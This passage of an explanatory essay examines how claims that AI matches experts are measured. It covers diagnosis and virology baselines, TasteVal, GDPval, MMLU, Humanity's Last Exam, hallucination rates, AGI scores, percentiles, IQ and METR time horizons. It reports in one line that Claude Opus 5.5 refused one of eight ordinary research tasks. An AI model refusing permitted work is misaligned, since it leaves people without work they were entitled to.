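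The doctors had a median of 12 years' experience, but all were generalists, 17 of them in primary care. In practice they would refer many such patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues also barred them from using search engines and other online medical sources. This was reasonable because the cases and their answers are online, but it took away tools that doctors normally have. The doctors had no time limit and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, though the researchers had asked them to complete as many cases as possible, which may have encouraged speed.

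The 85.5 percent figure covers all 304 cases, while the doctors saw only the 56 most recent. This mismatch did not inflate MAI-DxO's lead, because AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set. Most of the 56 also appeared after the models' training data ended, which makes contamination an unlikely explanation.

MAI-DxO also beat the doctors without ordering every available test. Its most accurate version cost $7,184 per case, compared with $2,963 for the doctors, but a cheaper version got 79.9 percent right for about $2,400. Much of the ability came from the underlying model, since OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6 percent with a simple prompt.

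The study is good evidence that the system outperforms unaided generalists on rare and difficult cases. Nori and colleagues ask whether it should be compared with one doctor or with a hospital's whole team of generalists and specialists. Their data could answer a small part of that question. The doctors gave 764 diagnoses, nearly 14 per case, which is enough to estimate how well a panel of generalists would do by vote, but a hospital team would also include specialists.

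### Virologists, and novices in a laboratory

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, has 322 questions about solving practical problems in virology laboratories. Virologists answered questions in their own specialties, with access to the web, and averaged 22.1 percent. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent and outscored 94 percent of the virologists on the questions matched to their specialties.

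This baseline is fairer to the humans than Microsoft's, and the claim that o3 beat most experts on the test is sound. The result drew attention in AI safety debates because the questions concern practical know-how, which people usually learn through laboratory work. But a written test could not show how much a model would help someone in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group had access to AI models and the other had only the internet, and both attempted a series of laboratory tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core series, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). Each group had about 76 people.

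The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The trial therefore gives no sign of a large benefit, though it was too small to rule out a moderate one. It also used models from mid-2025, and later models may help more.

The two studies are compatible. A model can surpass most virologists in knowledge while a beginner who uses it still fails, perhaps because the beginner doesn't know what to ask or lacks the manual skill to follow good advice. The trial is the more relevant evidence of what novices can do with AI.

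### What "2.3 times as efficient" means

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a research benchmark, sets a higher standard because it compares models with the best expert on each task. It gives models and people eight open-ended problems in AI research, on topics such as selecting training data. The model or person designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent writes and runs the code. Everyone gets the same 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip.

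The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each had 4 to 16 paid hours to read up on the field beforehand, but could not use AI to design experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

The main measure is the chip time the expert needs to reach a given score, divided by the chip time the model needs. Two runs rarely end at the same score, so the comparison uses the final score of the weaker one. If an expert uses all 40 hours to reach a score that the model passed after 20, the model's multiplier for that run is 40/20, or 2. Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean of these multipliers, so a multiplier of 2 and a multiplier of 1/2 average to 1.

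Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3. On a typical task, it would need about 17 hours of chip time to match what the best expert achieved in 40. Its final results were much closer to the experts', improving on a deliberately weak solution 1.14 times as much as theirs did. "2.3 times as efficient" therefore describes a saving in experimental time, not research that is 2.3 times as good.

The figure is also imprecise, with a 95 percent range from 1.15 to 4.37, because the multipliers varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out barely changes the result (2.25). Opus 5.5 was the only model in the standard set-up whose range was entirely above 1. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 1.72, with a range from 0.75 to 3.70, so it may or may not be ahead of the experts.

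### From the test to the job

The step from "outscores experts on the test" to "can do the experts' work" needs four premises:

1. The tasks are a fair sample of the work.
2. The experts and the model worked under fair conditions.
3. The grading identified the better work.
4. Success on the test carries over to practice.

#### Are the tasks representative?

Every study here leaves out important parts of the job. GDPval includes registered nurses but no physical work, and it excludes tasks that depend on talking to other people or on a company's own software. A claim about any single occupation would rest on five tasks. Microsoft's cases include no healthy patients, so the study doesn't show how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease that isn't there. TasteVal supplies the research problem, although choosing a problem is a large part of a researcher's skill.

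The choice of fields matters too. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue against sampling occupations by their share of the economy, because AI's early revenue will be concentrated in fewer fields. They picked areas such as chip design, trading and cybersecurity, and left out government, real estate and insurance. The best model they tested scored 12 percent. That score can't be compared directly with GDPval's 84.9, which is based on comparisons with a person's work, but it shows that models still fail at many difficult professional tasks.

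The evidence supports the claim that AI matches or beats professionals at well-specified work on a computer, which already covers a great deal of paid work, but it doesn't extend to whole occupations. In support of this narrower claim, defenders can point out that no test covers a whole job, and that professionals rated the 220 GDPval tasks 4.5 out of 5 on average for representativeness. Tests that use hard cases may also understate ability, since a system that diagnoses rare diseases might do even better on common ones.

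#### Were the conditions fair?

Microsoft's doctors are the clearest case of people working under a handicap. GDPval also favours the model, though less obviously, because its requests spell out everything the model needs. At work, finding out what a client wants can take much of the effort. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42 percent of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

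The best reply is that many conditions favour the humans. TasteVal compared the average of a model's six runs with the best of two or more expert attempts, chosen afterwards. An expert run cost $9,123, including pay, and an Opus 5.5 run cost $282, so for the price of one expert run a laboratory could run the model about 32 times and keep the best result. GDPval's graders compared models with experienced people whom OpenAI had screened by interview, not with typical members of the occupation.

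The doctors worked without their usual aids, but to match MAI-DxO, those aids would have had to more than double the best doctor's accuracy and quadruple the average. Colleagues and specialists might have achieved that on some cases. A search engine alone probably would not have, unless it turned up the published answer.

#### Did the grading find the better work?

Professional work often has no single right answer, and GDPval's human graders agreed with each other only 71 percent of the time. The blinding was imperfect because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name and Claude often wrote in the first person. Graders may also reward polish. In the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first overall and did best on matters such as layout, although GPT-5 did best on accuracy.

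A count of wins also doesn't show how bad the losses are. Patwardhan and colleagues had other professionals re-examine the comparisons that GPT-5 lost. These reviewers rated about 29 percent of the losing work as bad or catastrophic. Roughly 3 percent of all the losing work would have been catastrophic in real use, for example by giving a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 lost about 61 percent of its comparisons, so nearly 2 in every 100 pieces of its work were catastrophic. An employer might care more about those two than about the other 98. But nobody rated the professionals' work for catastrophes, so GPT-5's rate can't be compared with theirs.

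If graders disagree because they sometimes pick the worse work at random, the result moves towards 50 percent, which would understate a clear lead like GPT-5.5's. Bias towards a style is a more serious concern because it would not average out. Other studies are less exposed to this bias. TasteVal computes its scores with a program and uses no judge of quality. The language model that marked Microsoft's cases disagreed with human doctors on 5 of 112 diagnoses, and the doctors thought it too strict in four of those five.

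#### Does success carry over to practice?

The speed of a model says little about the time it saves, because somebody has to check the result. Patwardhan and colleagues worked this out for GPT-5. A professional needed 404 minutes for an average task, and GPT-5 finished 90 times as fast, in about 4.5 minutes. But reviewing its work took 109 minutes, and if the work wasn't good enough, the professional had to do the task anyway. Treating 39 percent of the results as good enough, the overall gain is

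404 / (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404) = 1.12.

A model 90 times as fast would thus have made the professional only 12 percent faster. By the same formula, with GPT-5.5's 84.9 percent and the same model and review times, the professional would finish a little over twice as fast. This assumes that a tie is good enough to use and that the model makes no costly mistakes.

The models' lead may also shrink in messier conditions. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method from the models on four tasks, because real research problems rarely come with one. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. The experts had the scoring method, so the lower figure understates how the model would compare with experts who also lacked it.

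Sceptics can also point to the wider economy. Barton notes that AI has so far added little, if anything, to productivity growth in US statistics, despite steep rises in benchmark scores. Patwardhan and colleagues give the usual reply that technologies such as electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. National statistics would look much the same whether adoption was slow or benchmark performance transferred poorly to real work, so they can't settle the dispute. Studies of people doing real tasks with and without AI are a better way to separate the two explanations.

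### Measuring people and AI together

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) call for such studies in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*. They argue that tests of AI alone against people alone show only whether the AI could replace the person. They would rather researchers measured how much better a person does with the AI. They also argue that, because developers improve what benchmarks reward, testing AI alone pushes them towards systems that replace workers and away from skills such as asking a good question or admitting uncertainty.

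An AI's score when working alone can also be a poor guide to how well it performs in a team with people. Kulveit and colleagues cite research by Bansal and colleagues, who found that making an AI more accurate on its own can make the team less effective, because people find it harder to predict when the AI will be wrong. Chen and Chan found that non-experts wrote better when a model commented on their drafts, while experts did worse when a model wrote the first draft. Another study found that human-AI teams judged the quality of systematic reviews better than either humans or AI alone.

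The obvious objection is that recruiting people takes far longer than running a model on a fixed set of questions. By the time a study is finished, the model may be out of date, as happened with the laboratory trial. In response, Kulveit and colleagues propose three levels of testing. Quick benchmarks of the model alone would screen every model, simulated users would help refine the design, and real participants would test systems close to release. They accept that simulated users are poor substitutes for people, partly because simulations don't reproduce fatigue or the full range of human biases.

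A harder objection is that some work may no longer need a team. If Claude gets every accounting task right and junior accountants average 37 percent, a junior accountant who overrules it will usually make the result worse. Kulveit and colleagues want to keep solo tests and agree that a self-driving car must perform on its own. The appropriate test depends on how people will use the system, and the solo score is more informative for a model that works unsupervised.

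Kulveit and colleagues' case is strongest where people remain in control of the task. They argue that testing an AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk of its misuse, because a person can add what the AI lacks. In the laboratory trial, solo testing instead overestimated the risk, since models that did well on virology questions gave novices no clear advantage. Nobody could have predicted from the solo scores alone whether they would understate or overstate the risk.

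## Percentages of human knowledge and of work

Some headline claims, made without a human baseline, credit AI with a percentage of something much bigger than a test, such as human knowledge, a company's code or a country's work. A percentage that is accurate for one total can be badly wrong for another, and the total is often the first thing people leave out when they shorten a result.

### Has AI absorbed human knowledge?

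In January 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops AI models, said that AI training had already used up the "cumulative sum of human knowledge" (Fortune, 2025). He was talking about the supply of human-made training data, not about whether a model can use what it trained on.

According to Gamepressure, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that in perhaps two or three years AI would probably generate 90 percent of the world's knowledge. His figure is a forecast of who will produce knowledge, not an estimate of how much a model knows. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, predicted that AI would cut the cost of producing an extra piece of knowledge to zero. Axios' *New AI hype alert* (2024) objected that this treats knowledge as a quantifiable good, like widgets from a factory.

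None of these three statements defines a total, and it is hard to see how one could. Someone who can multiply knows that 7 × 8 is 56 and can work out the product of any two numbers, which could count as one skill or as infinitely many facts. A count that gave the germ theory of disease the same weight as an old bus timetable would be useless, but there is no agreed scale of importance. Much knowledge, such as how hard to press when kneading dough, isn't written down. Even written knowledge may exist only on paper, as askalibrarian points out in *The Digital Delusion* when disputing that AI has absorbed "all of human knowledge". That is a good objection to "all", but it doesn't supply a percentage either.

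A test can't sample human knowledge the way a pollster samples a thousand people to estimate a country's opinion, because knowledge has no definite population to draw questions from. A test score therefore estimates only how a model would do on more questions of the same kind. People have nonetheless come to treat two tests as measures of human knowledge as a whole, and the two gave very different impressions of the same generation of models.

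### MMLU and the 89.8 percent expert

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the MMLU test. It covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and has 14,079 test questions with four options each. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice material for professional exams. The mix of subjects therefore partly reflects which exams have practice questions online.

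The best model in the 2020 paper, a question-answering system called UnifiedQA, scored 48.9 percent, and GPT-3 scored 43.9. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated "expert-level" accuracy at about 89.8 percent without giving the test to a panel of experts. For each exam behind the questions, they used the accuracy of a test-taker at the 95th percentile, which was around 87 percent on the US medical licensing exam. Where they had no such information, they made what they called an "educated guess".

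The resulting expert is a composite. In a high-school subject, the expert may be a very good school student. But nobody is in the top 5 percent in all 57 subjects, so the figure is far too high a standard for one person.

In December 2023, Google's *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) announced that Gemini Ultra, with a score of 90.0 percent, was the first model "to outperform human experts on MMLU". Its lead over the expert figure was 0.2 points, or about 28 questions. With this many questions, a score of 90 percent has a margin of about half a point either way from sampling error alone. The expert figure is also uncertain, by an unknown amount, because it is partly a guess.

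The 90.0 percent also came from an unusual procedure in which Gemini Ultra worked through each question 32 times. If enough attempts agreed, the majority answer counted. Otherwise, the model's single most likely answer did. According to *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report, the model scored 84.0 percent when it gave only its single most likely answer, and GPT-4 scored 84.2 percent under the same conditions. The full procedure raised GPT-4's score to 87.3 percent. Google's product page listed GPT-4 at 86.4 percent, with a note that the prompting techniques differed.

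"Outperformed human experts" was too strong a claim for a 0.2-point lead over an estimate. It would have been more modest, and in one respect more impressive, to say that a single model had come close to the level of a top candidate across 57 subjects, which no person could do.

Gemini Ultra's 90 percent on MMLU was the share of that test's questions it answered correctly, not a share of any wider body of knowledge. Because each question has four options, someone who knows 87 percent of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 90. By early 2025 the leading models all scored above 90 percent, and the test was saturated.

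### Humanity's Last Exam

The replacement, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), was designed to be hard. It has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees. One question is how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another is which syllables in a verse of the Psalms are closed, according to recent research on medieval Hebrew pronunciation.

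Before human reviewers saw a question, the organisers put it to several leading AI models. They rejected questions the models could answer, and kept a multiple-choice question only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. Contributors had a financial incentive to find the models' weak spots, since the best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached the human reviewers, who helped select the final set.

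The first published scores ranged from 2.7 percent for GPT-4o to 13.4 percent for o3-mini, which was tested only on the questions without images. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that these low scores are "partially by design". The exam left out questions that models answered correctly during screening, so a model could know the answers to most of the original questions and still score very low. The scores were above zero partly because models don't always give the same answer twice, so a model may correctly answer a question it got wrong during screening.

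Suppose a later model scores 26 percent. It has answered 650 of the 2,500 questions, all of which got past earlier models. Now treat the 70,000 attempts as separate questions, and suppose that the model can answer all 57,000 that the screening removed and 26 percent of the 13,000 that it let through. Its score on the whole pool would be

(57,000 + 0.26 × 13,000) / 70,000 = 86 percent.

The calculation is generous, because some attempts were probably rewordings of the same question and a new model may miss a few questions that older models got right. Still, it shows that one model could score 26 or 86 percent depending on whether the easy questions were kept. Neither figure would be a share of human knowledge, because the contributors were looking for difficult questions.

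In early 2025, leading models scored over 90 percent on one broad test of academic knowledge and less than 15 percent on another. The two scores cannot both be the share of human knowledge that the models had.

The exam remains useful for comparing models and tracking progress on hard questions, although some of its reference answers are wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found faulty reference answers for 16 of 99 physics questions. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50 percent by the end of 2025. They also wrote that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with definite answers, but would not by itself show that a model could do research independently.

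### A "hallucination rate" of 59 percent

A score that counts only right answers treats declining to answer the same as giving a wrong answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two. Its test has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer without a search engine, and the instructions tell them to decline unless they are confident.

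One of the published measures is the "hallucination rate". With i wrong answers, p partly correct answers and a questions declined, it is

i / (p + i + a).

The rate excludes fully correct answers. It is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly when it could have declined.

If a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, gets 236 wrong and declines 164, its hallucination rate is 59 percent, because it gave wrong answers to 236 of the 400 questions it didn't get right. It was wrong on only 23.6 percent of all the questions and on 28 percent of the 836 it answered, though a reader could easily take the hallucination rate to mean that 59 percent of what the model says is false. The 28 percent figure probably matters most to someone reading one of the model's answers.

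The rate can rise as a model improves. A model that got 990 questions right and ten wrong, and never declined to answer, would have a hallucination rate of 100 percent.

Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26 percent, among the lower ones in the 2025 results, but it answered only 16 percent of the questions correctly. It was therefore wrong on 26 percent of the remaining 84 percent, or about 22 percent of all questions. Leaving aside partly correct answers, it gave more wrong answers than right ones. The imaginary model above has more than twice Haiku's hallucination rate, yet its answers are much more likely to be correct.

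A high hallucination rate can also indicate a real problem. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, tied for the highest accuracy in 2025, at 39 percent, but had a hallucination rate of 81 percent. It answered about 49 percent of all questions wrongly, more than it got right, even though it was told to decline when unsure.

Jackson and colleagues also report an index that subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. The imaginary model would score 36.4 on it. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original results. Because the questions were filtered to be hard for leading models, none of these percentages measures how often a chatbot is wrong about everyday matters.

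### The AGI score

Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on MMLU, later co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a more ambitious percentage. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive abilities. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that underlies most modern IQ tests, and gives each 10 points, for a total AGI score out of 100.

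| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The score at least has a definite denominator, 100 points. But the points don't measure distance or time, so 57 percent doesn't mean that GPT-5 was a little over halfway to human-level AI. The last few points could take a month or a decade. A score of 100 also means mastery of every ability on the list, so a typical graduate might fall short of it too.

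The total depends on the weights. GPT-5 averages 90 percent on the first four abilities in the table and 35 percent on the other six. If the first four made up 60 percent of the score instead of 40, GPT-5 would get

0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 35 = 68 percent.

If long-term memory storage counted for 30 percent and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall to 44 percent. An employer who wanted help only with written work might leave out sight, hearing and speed, which would give GPT-5 a score of 63 percent. Each of these choices is defensible. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable.

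GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 on every ability, so no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. The score is therefore much better evidence of progress between the two models than of how much progress remained.

Adding up points also lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that it shouldn't, because a mind that can't form new memories has a problem that good algebra won't fix. He averages the results of a range of formulas, from the ordinary mean to others that punish low scores more and more severely. GPT-5 drops to 24 percent and GPT-4 to 7. (His starting figure for GPT-5 is 58 percent, a point higher than in the table.)

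The argument about memory is good, but the 24 percent is no more reliable than the 57. One of the formulas is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. A single zero makes the result zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number and gets 16 percent for GPT-5. If he had scored the missing memory as 1 percent, a difference hardly anyone would notice in practice, the geometric mean would have been about 39 percent.

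Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total "could be misleading". For example, a system could score 90 percent overall but be unable to store any long-term memories. They sensibly recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total, though headlines have little room for them.

### 372 problems out of 4,000

A count of successes also needs a denominator, the number of attempts. In OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026, the model succeeded on about 9 percent of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried.

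The release has almost two manuscripts for each problem with a result, so dividing its 722 manuscripts by 4,000 problems gives the wrong rate, 18 percent. The 9 percent figure includes partial progress, so it is not a rate of complete solutions. It also assumes that each result corresponds to one of the problems OpenAI tried. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) describes the 372 as "groups" of results, and if some groups cover several problems, the true rate is higher.

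Errors have made little difference to the percentage so far. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of release. Even if each was the only paper on its problem, 369 problems would remain, or 9.2 percent.

The larger uncertainty is what the 4,000 problems represent. They were not a random sample of all the open problems in mathematics, which nobody has listed, and they surely varied in difficulty and importance. The result therefore doesn't show that AI can solve 9 percent of open problems. It also doesn't show that the model is a poor mathematician, because there is no human success rate to compare it with. People seldom publish how many problems they tried and gave up on.

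A fixed list of problems, chosen before anyone knows which ones AI will solve, would provide a useful denominator. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* presents its collection of open problems partly in this way, and includes mathematicians' judgments of how significant each problem is. The percentage solved would still describe only the problems on that list, but it could be compared from year to year.

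### Shares of code and of wages

Claims about the percentage of code written by AI can refer to at least three totals. Suppose that in one month an assistant offers a team of programmers 2,000 suggestions, and they accept 600 (30%). These supply 6,000 of the 10,000 lines the team writes (60%). After review, the team merges 80 changes into its product. Twenty of them (25%) consist entirely of AI code, and 72 (90%) contain at least some.

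The company could then truthfully announce that programmers accepted 30 percent of the assistant's suggestions, that AI wrote 60 percent of the lines, or that AI's share of merged changes was 25 percent by the strict count or 90 percent by the loose one. The first figure is an acceptance rate, so it doesn't measure AI's share of the code.

None of the four shows how much of the programmers' work AI has done. Routine code is quick to write, so AI may write a large share of the lines and save little time. The count can also understate AI's contribution. If an agent spends an hour finding a fault and corrects it by changing one line, it adds only that line to the total, even though a programmer might have needed two days to find the fault.

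Estimates for a whole economy also require a way to combine different jobs. MIT's Iceberg Index (*The Iceberg Index*, 2025) weights them by pay. For each occupation, it scores the skills required by their importance, how common they are and whether AI could perform them. A skill counts as automatable if language models can use existing tools to do the relevant tasks. The result is the share of wages attached to work that AI could technically do.

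This is a long way from a share of jobs. Imagine an economy with 100 lawyers who earn $150,000 each and 100 cleaners who earn $30,000 each. If AI could do half of the lawyers' work by value and none of the cleaners', exposure by wages would be

(0.5 × 150,000) / (150,000 + 30,000) = 42 percent.

The figure would be 25 percent if it counted people instead of pay. The number of jobs lost could be zero, if the lawyers used the time to take on more clients, or quite large, if their firms needed fewer of them. The index is meant to show where AI could have an effect before employment figures change, and wages are a sensible measure for that purpose. But a tool can be "technically able" to do a task and still be too unreliable or expensive to use. An estimate based on the tools of 2025 will also miss whatever later models can do.

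### Do 95 percent of companies gain nothing?

Sceptics often cite the claim that 95 percent of organisations gain nothing from generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from MIT's NANDA initiative, but accounts differ on what it is a percentage of. beSpacific's *MIT report* quotes a summary in which about 5 percent of pilot programmes achieved rapid revenue growth, while the vast majority had little or no measurable effect on profit and loss. INSEAD Knowledge's *The Trap Behind AI Experimentation* applies the 95 percent to investments, while BigDATAwire reports that 95 percent of company AI projects fail.

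Pilots, investments and organisations can give very different results. If every pilot has a 5 percent chance of success and a company runs ten of them independently, its chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40 percent.

In that case 95 percent of pilots would fail, but only 60 percent of companies would have no successful pilot. The share of money wasted could be lower still, because companies tend to expand the projects that work and drop the rest.

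The definition of failure matters even more. BigDATAwire points out that the report counted pilots without sustained profit gains as failures even if they brought some benefit, and gave little explanation of how it arrived at the 95 percent. A tool that saved staff an hour of paperwork a day could count as a failure if nobody traced the savings to the company's accounts. The report also found that projects with outside partners reached deployment about 67 percent of the time and internal ones about 33 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that 95 percent achieved nothing.

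According to the summary that beSpacific quotes, the researchers interviewed 150 leaders, surveyed 350 employees and examined 300 publicly known AI deployments. This is reasonable evidence that many companies in 2025 had not yet seen generative AI affect their profits, but poor evidence that the technology was useless to them. It also can't show how companies are doing with the much stronger models of late 2026.

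## Percentiles, IQ scores and task lengths

Developers and commentators often describe AI on scales made for people, such as percentiles, IQ points and hours of human work. They use these scales because a person's rank among test-takers and the time a person needs for a job are easy to define, whereas human knowledge has no agreed total. The figures mean little unless the reader knows which people the AI is being compared with.

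### GPT-4 and the bar exam

A percentile is the share of a group that scored below a given result. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test for a licence to practise law in the US, with a score in about the top 10 percent of test-takers. The score was 298 out of 400, enough to pass in every state that used this exam.

Eric Martínez re-examined the claim in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). He took the score of 298 as given but compared it with the scores of different test-takers.

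| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers in Illinois | About 90th percentile | – |
| All test-takers in a July sitting | Below 69th | About 48th |
| First-time test-takers | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| Those who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

Most law graduates first sit the exam in July. The February group includes many people who failed in July, so it is easier to beat.

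Which row to use depends on the claim. A claim that GPT-4 could pass doesn't need a percentile, because 298 was a pass. For a comparison with lawyers, the natural group is the people who passed. GPT-4 scored near the middle of that group overall, but about 85 percent of the group did better on the essays. Its overall score was remarkable for 2023, though well below the top tenth. Martínez also questioned how GPT-4's essays were graded, so the 298 itself is uncertain.

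### One model at the 93rd and 49th percentiles

OpenAI used a percentile again in September 2024, when it placed o1 in the 89th percentile on Codeforces, a website that runs timed programming contests. OpenAI's announcement described the comparison group only as "human competitors". Anyone can sign up for Codeforces, so its competitors range from beginners to some of the best contest programmers in the world, but most professional programmers never take part. Professionals rarely practise contest problems, so o1 might have ranked even higher among them, but its rank on the work they are paid to do could have been quite different.

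OpenAI also trained a version of o1 for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. This version reached the 93rd percentile on Codeforces but only the 49th at the 2024 olympiad. The olympiad allowed 50 submissions per problem, compared with 10 on Codeforces, but the opponents were much stronger because each country sends only a few students, usually picked through national contests.

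### What an IQ score assumes

An IQ score is also a rank. The makers of an IQ test give it to a representative sample of a population and set the scale, usually separately for each age group, so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. If the scores follow a bell curve, someone who scores 115 did better than about 84 percent of the population, and someone who scores 130 did better than about 98 percent.

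In April 2025 TrackingAI, a website run by the journalist Maxim Lott, reported that OpenAI's o3 had scored an IQ of 136 on an online test from Mensa Norway. On the usual scale, about one person in 120 scores that high. On a second test, whose questions were not online, o3 scored 116, a score that about one person in seven reaches.

An IQ score assumes that the test-taker worked under the same conditions as the people in the sample. Mensa Norway's test allows 25 minutes for 35 visual puzzles, which is a different constraint for a program that can process text far faster than a person. The score also assumes that the test-taker hasn't seen the puzzles before. The 20-point gap between o3's scores on the two tests is one reason to doubt that it hadn't, though the tests may also have differed in difficulty.

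The more important assumption is that the score predicts the same things for a model as for a person. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so 35 puzzles can indicate something about a person's memory, vocabulary and likely success at school. Psychologists established those links by studying people. In the AGI score described earlier, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, a combination that would be very strange in a healthy adult. An IQ of 136 can therefore make a model sound more capable than it is, though it can also undersell the model, since few people with that IQ could answer specialist questions in physics, chemistry and biology.

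Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so they do have something like general ability. An IQ-style scale could use this pattern if it compared models with each other. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes one such scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Its drawback is that a point has no everyday meaning.

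So it is reasonable to read the 136 as meaning that only one person in 120 would solve as many of these puzzles as o3 did. The claim that o3 is more intelligent than 99 percent of people depends on correlations found in humans, which nobody has shown to hold for AI.

### Equal steps on a scale

Percentiles also distort the distances between models. Codeforces rates competitors on an Elo scale, as in chess, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger side will win. With a gap of d points, the stronger side's expected share of wins is

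1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

GPT-4o had a rating of 808, o1-preview (an early version of o1) had 1,258, and o1 had 1,673. The gaps of 450 and 415 Elo points are nearly equal, so o1-preview should beat GPT-4o about 93 percent of the time, and o1 should beat o1-preview about 92 percent of the time. GPT-4o was in the 11th percentile, o1-preview in the 62nd and o1 in the 89th. The first gap therefore covers 51 percentile points and the second only 27, because far more competitors have ratings in the first gap.

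The same problem affects benchmarks that report the percentage of questions answered correctly. If 40 of the 100 problems on a mathematics test depend on the same trick, a model that learns the trick could jump from 30 to 70 percent. A later model might make a deeper advance that helps with only five problems, and on a graph of the scores, progress would seem to have almost stopped. If the test had instead included five problems of the first kind and 40 of the second, the first advance would have looked small and the second large.

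Scores like these can usually rank models, and they can show when a model first reaches a milestone, but they can't show that a rise from 30 to 50 percent is as large an advance as one from 50 to 70. To judge whether progress has sped up, researchers can either look at which problems the new model solved or use a unit that has a meaning outside the test, such as time.

### How METR measures task length

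METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced such a unit in March 2025. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR explains the procedure on the web page where it publishes the estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR begins with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it used in early 2026 had 228 tasks, ranging in length from about a second to more than 20 hours. Each has clear instructions and a program that checks the result.

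METR then pays professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. According to Nguyen and Fithian, about four people typically attempt each task, but METR has no usable measured time for 29 percent of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate.

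Next, the model attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. With t for the length of the task and p for the chance of success, the curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t).

The left side is the log-odds of success, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. It is zero when p is 50 percent, which happens when t equals h, so h is the 50 percent horizon. The log-odds fall by the slope, β, each time the task length doubles. The fit uses the logarithm of task length because an extra hour matters much more for a one-hour task than for a 20-hour one.

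Suppose that a model has a horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.7. At 80 percent success, the odds are 0.8/0.2, or 4, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 0.7 gives 1.98, so the task has to be about two doublings shorter than 8 hours. The 80 percent horizon is

8 / 2^1.98 = 2.0 hours.

The same curve gives the model's chances at other lengths.

| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted success |
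|---|---|
| 1 hour | 89% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 4 hours | 67% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 32 hours | 20% |

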